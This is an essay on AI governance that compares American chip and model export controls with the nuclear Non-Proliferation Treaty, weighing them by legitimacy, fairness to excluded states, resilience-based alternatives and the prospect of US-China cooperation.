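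In 1981 Kenneth Waltz disputed the premise that fewer nuclear states are safer, arguing that more of them might mean more caution because each would fear retaliation. His argument does not apply well to terrorists, who are hard to threaten with retaliation. A better objection to unequal access to AI is that those who have it may be the danger. A few companies or governments racing one another could lose control of a system or use it to dominate everyone else, and keeping chips from terrorists would not prevent either.

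Hendrycks and colleagues answer with what they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If one superpower seemed close to dominance, a rival would corrupt its training runs or disable its data centres, and the threat of this would restrain both. But the rival would have to notice the project in time, judge it correctly and attack it without starting a war. The threat also protects only countries able to carry it out, so a country such as Brazil would have to trust the United States and China to keep each other in check.

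### Who may decide for everyone else

Shampa Biswas, a political scientist, argues in *Nuclear Desire* (2014) that the nonproliferation regime makes existing arsenals look normal by treating other countries' wish for the bomb as the problem. She does not conclude that every country should have nuclear weapons. In an earlier article, she criticized India's government for using the charge of nuclear apartheid to serve nationalism at home.

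Vashistha (2026) makes a related complaint about AI dependence in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, objecting that the rest of the world has little say in how developers build and test AI or how governments control it. Lacking good AI affects more of ordinary life than lacking nuclear weapons, since a country without it may have slower hospitals, weaker companies and poorer defences against hackers.

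One argument for unequal access is that nobody has a duty to sell AI, and somebody has to decide who gets it. If every government had to agree before a company could withhold a model that was good at hacking, a single government could force its release by objecting.

That answer is right about a company's own products, but American rules go further. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US government can stop a Taiwanese factory from selling to a third country. Cutting off an existing customer is also different from refusing a new one, because a hospital that has reorganized its work around a model and then loses it is worse off than if the developer had never offered it. These points support a duty to give reasons and reasonable notice, though not a right to the technology. The United States could have met that duty before the June 2026 cut-off with little harm, unless the danger was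 immediate.

### Unequal, but on agreed terms

Many defenders of the nuclear treaty accept its inequality only on certain conditions. William Walker, a British scholar of the nuclear order, describes the five nuclear powers as holding their weapons on a kind of temporary trust while everyone worked towards disarmament. Nina Tannenwald, in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2013), and the German political scientist Harald Müller also argue that governments cooperate less with a regime they think is unfair.

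A regime may need some fairness to last. The evidence is hard to interpret because governments also cite unfairness to excuse decisions they made for other reasons, and India's private papers from 1968 show its officials doing this. But even a partly insincere grievance can matter, because it makes refusal easier to defend at home and wins sympathy abroad.

The best-known proposal for a similar bargain on AI is Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), whose title recalls Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. O'Keefe, a legal researcher, wants the United States and its allies to make three commitments:

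- to regulate the most advanced AI at home, so that it does not endanger the public or other countries
- to share the benefits, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out
- to coordinate, through export controls among other means, so that countries outside the group cannot undermine the first two commitments.

The diffusion rule did something like the third and a little of the second, by offering chips in return for security. It did nothing like the first, because it put no safety limits on models that American companies trained in the United States.

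The nuclear record gives the excluded states good reason to distrust such bargains. The five nuclear powers got what they wanted from the Non-Proliferation Treaty at once, but much of what they promised in return is still undone. The other members lost most of their leverage in 1995, when they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely instead of keeping the option to let it lapse. AI could leave excluded states with even less leverage, because a country that got far enough ahead might no longer need anyone's cooperation.

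A better-designed agreement could reduce the problem by requiring both sides to deliver continuously. For example, Malaysia could report every advanced chip on its soil and let inspectors count them. In return, the United States would guarantee a yearly supply of chips, give 90 days' notice before cutting off any model, and let a joint body test the most capable US systems. The agreement would end after five years unless a majority of the supplier countries and a majority of the buyers each voted to renew it, so the buyers could end it by themselves. The nuclear treaty, by contrast, let a simple majority decide on its extension in 1995, even over the objections of the rest.

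Even so, Malaysia's vote would matter only if Washington still wanted its help with smuggling or security in five years. The design also does nothing for a country with few chips to report and no data centres to inspect. Such a country has little to withhold, so it would depend on O'Keefe's second commitment, which is closer to aid than to exchange.

### Resilience instead of denial

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the goal of nonproliferation itself. They use the term for any policy that limits how many actors can get powerful AI, including chip controls, developer licences and bans on open-weight models. They think such policies cannot hold for long because many organizations publish their methods and training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would need ever harsher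 rules to get the same effect.

Critics also think these policies do harm. If only three companies may offer capable models, then banks, hospitals and power companies will all rely on those three, and one flaw will expose everybody at once. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Outside researchers would also lose the deep access they need to study the models' dangers. And a government that relies on keeping model weights secret has few other protections once somebody leaks them.

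Narayanan and Kapoor would put the effort into resilience, meaning a society's ability to limit damage and recover from it. Their later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, gives examples such as AI-assisted security testing for schools and hospitals, rewards for people who report software flaws, and better screening of synthetic DNA orders. It points out that automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders made them a core part of their work.

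The essay also cites US export controls on encryption software, an earlier attempt to control a general-purpose technology. The government argued that encryption would help criminals, and it began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. The episode is a useful warning about controls that officials justify by imagining the worst use. But encryption mainly protects people, so it is easier to argue for lifting controls on it than on a model that can design a pathogen.

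Hendrycks and colleagues believe attackers have the advantage in biology and critical infrastructure. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but a power station may run old control software for years, and a new vaccine takes months to make and distribute. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes another premise, that advanced AI will spread slowly through society. If it spreads quickly, institutions will have less time to adapt.

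On biology, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can guard those steps whatever AI can do. On speed, they note that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI, so their case for resilience does not rest on slow adoption. *AI as Normal Technology* concedes that some of the measures it favours, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. The later essay concedes that chip export controls are "a modest intervention".

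Their argument is strong against relying on denial alone. If denial provides only a few months, as they say, a country is safer afterwards only if it used those months to repair its systems. Their argument is weaker against denial that is meant to provide time for repairs, as Anthropic's staged release of Mythos was, and they allow that short-term restrictions might help. They also acknowledge a political problem. Resilience needs legislatures, agencies and thousands of local organizations to act, while a president can restrict one company in an afternoon, so a government that is bad at building resilience will keep choosing restrictions.

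### Consent, reciprocity, even application and results

The four tests of legitimacy give different verdicts on the nuclear treaty and on each of the main American AI rules.

| Regime | Consent | Reciprocity | Even application | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes, though some states joined under pressure | Real promises, partly kept | Weakened by India's exemption in 2008 | Few new nuclear states, which benefits nearly everyone |
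| Chip controls on China since 2022 | None | None | Looser since Washington began taking a share of sales | Far fewer chips, but Chinese models only months behind |
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 | None | Chips in return for security | Spain and Portugal in different groups without explanation | Abandoned before companies had to comply |
| Model cut-off, June 2026 | None | None | Canada and Russia treated alike | No benefit that the government has shown |
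| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | None | None in the rule, though Singapore is negotiating | American buyers exempt in the listed countries | Too early to judge |

An embargo on a rival, like CoCom's, rests on self-defence, so the controls on China should be judged by whether the threat is real and the measure fits it, rather than by consent. By that standard, refusing China the best chips is easier to defend than selling it the H200 for a 25% payment. The payment does not make the chips any safer if they are dangerous, and if they are not, the earlier refusal needs another justification.

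The tests matter most for countries that threaten nobody, such as Malaysia, Poland or Canada. Washington restricts them for its own security, or to keep the chips from others, so it owes them more than it owes a rival. The American rules do worst with these countries, and the June order is the clearest failure. It also has all the features that define an extraordinary intervention in the later Knight First Amendment Institute essay: it acted on a harm that officials expected, burdened people who had not caused it, and bypassed the normal process.

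The best defence of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is its results. Costa Ricans are safer if neither Brazil nor Argentina has the bomb, even though Costa Rica gained little else from the treaty. American AI rules could be defended in the same way if they prevented an attack that would have hurt people everywhere. If the rules only kept American companies ahead, Brazilians would bear the restrictions for someone else's benefit. Outsiders cannot easily tell which of these the rules are doing, because US law counts technological leadership as part of national security.

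### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Politicians and AI executives have compared AI with nuclear technology for years. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI equivalent of the IAEA, and OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested an AI equivalent of the US agency that regulates nuclear plants.

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares the president, who alone can order an American nuclear launch, with the head of an AI company, who can make a decision that might eventually harm millions of people. She finds the comparison useful as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility. But a launch kills directly, while the harm from an AI model comes later, when somebody misuses it.

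Private ownership also changes what a treaty would have to do. In 1968 governments owned every nuclear bomb, so a government that signed was promising to control its own conduct. A treaty on AI would need laws binding companies that want customers and may dislike the terms. The June cut-off shows that an American administration can control its companies quickly, which makes this difference smaller. It is less clear whether other countries could trust Washington to use that power against a company it also wants to succeed.

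AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI, as a general-purpose technology, is too different from nuclear technology to be governed by the same rules. Civilian and military AI are indeed much harder to separate than reactors and bombs. This makes denying access more harmful, because a country denied a model over fears of cyberattacks also loses it for teaching and medicine. Governments could still restrict a few dangerous abilities and leave the rest alone, so the objection does not show that every control is a mistake.

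The most serious difference is that a non-nuclear-weapon state knows what it has promised not to make, while governments have not agreed on what to forbid in AI. A ban on training large models would cover useful ones too. Hendrycks and colleagues offer a better candidate, a ban on publishing the weights of models as capable as an expert virologist. Testers would have to agree on what counts as expert, but publication would be easy to recognize. Such a ban could bind the United States and China as much as Malaysia, which would make it more like the Biological Weapons Convention, with its one rule for everybody, than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The clearest thing to forbid may therefore not require two classes of states.

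Critics sometimes overstate the contrast between AI and nuclear weapons. The later Knight First Amendment Institute essay says that AI has no physical bottleneck equivalent to enriched uranium. But advanced chips are a physical bottleneck for training the largest models, although they are harder to control than enriched uranium. The essay's claim is much closer to true once a developer has published a model's weights.

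### Would Washington and Beijing police others together?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each restrained their allies partly because they expected the other to do the same. The United States and China could jointly police AI only if they had a similar fear of third parties and each believed the other would not supply those parties.

The United States and China agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Former American officials cited in the same article said such talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses, which is a reason to attend even without expecting an agreement. The first dialogue took place by late September, while Beijing was courting other countries with open-source AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking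 AI guardrails*).

President Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to continue the dialogue, meet again by November, and set up a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

In November, Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The agreement would extend the understanding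 Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024 on human control over the use of nuclear weapons (Ford, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, 2026).

These agreements concern how the two powers behave towards each other, and none commits them to keeping AI from anyone else. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026), China's list of results from the September visit, includes a joint position by the two presidents that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. But on AI, the list includes only an exchange of views and the incident channel.

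The United States and China share some fears. Brookings' *From Geneva*, a July 2026 discussion of unofficial talks between the two countries, mentions cyberattacks and biological risks involving AI. Neither government would gain from a terrorist attack with a pathogen. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that if the United States guards its chips like fissile material, China may do the same, and they cite American help in securing Soviet nuclear material in the 1990s.

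But that help did not require Russia to give up anything it wanted to keep using. Tracking chips worldwide would mainly keep them out of China, so Beijing has little reason to help. Beijing also gains when other countries adopt Chinese models, whereas Moscow gained nothing when another country got the bomb and sometimes lost a good deal. Bessent described China as a source of danger rather than a partner in policing it when he said that keeping American AI companies ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

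A narrow agreement not to publish models with expert skill in making pathogens looks more realistic, because each side would give up little and both would be safer. Each side would still need a way to check the other's models before release. A broader agreement to ration AI among other countries might last longer than American rules alone, since buyers could no longer turn to China. But it would be no fairer, because other governments would face terms that two powers had settled between themselves, as the non-aligned states did in August 1967. They would need something like the Geneva committee to win changes.
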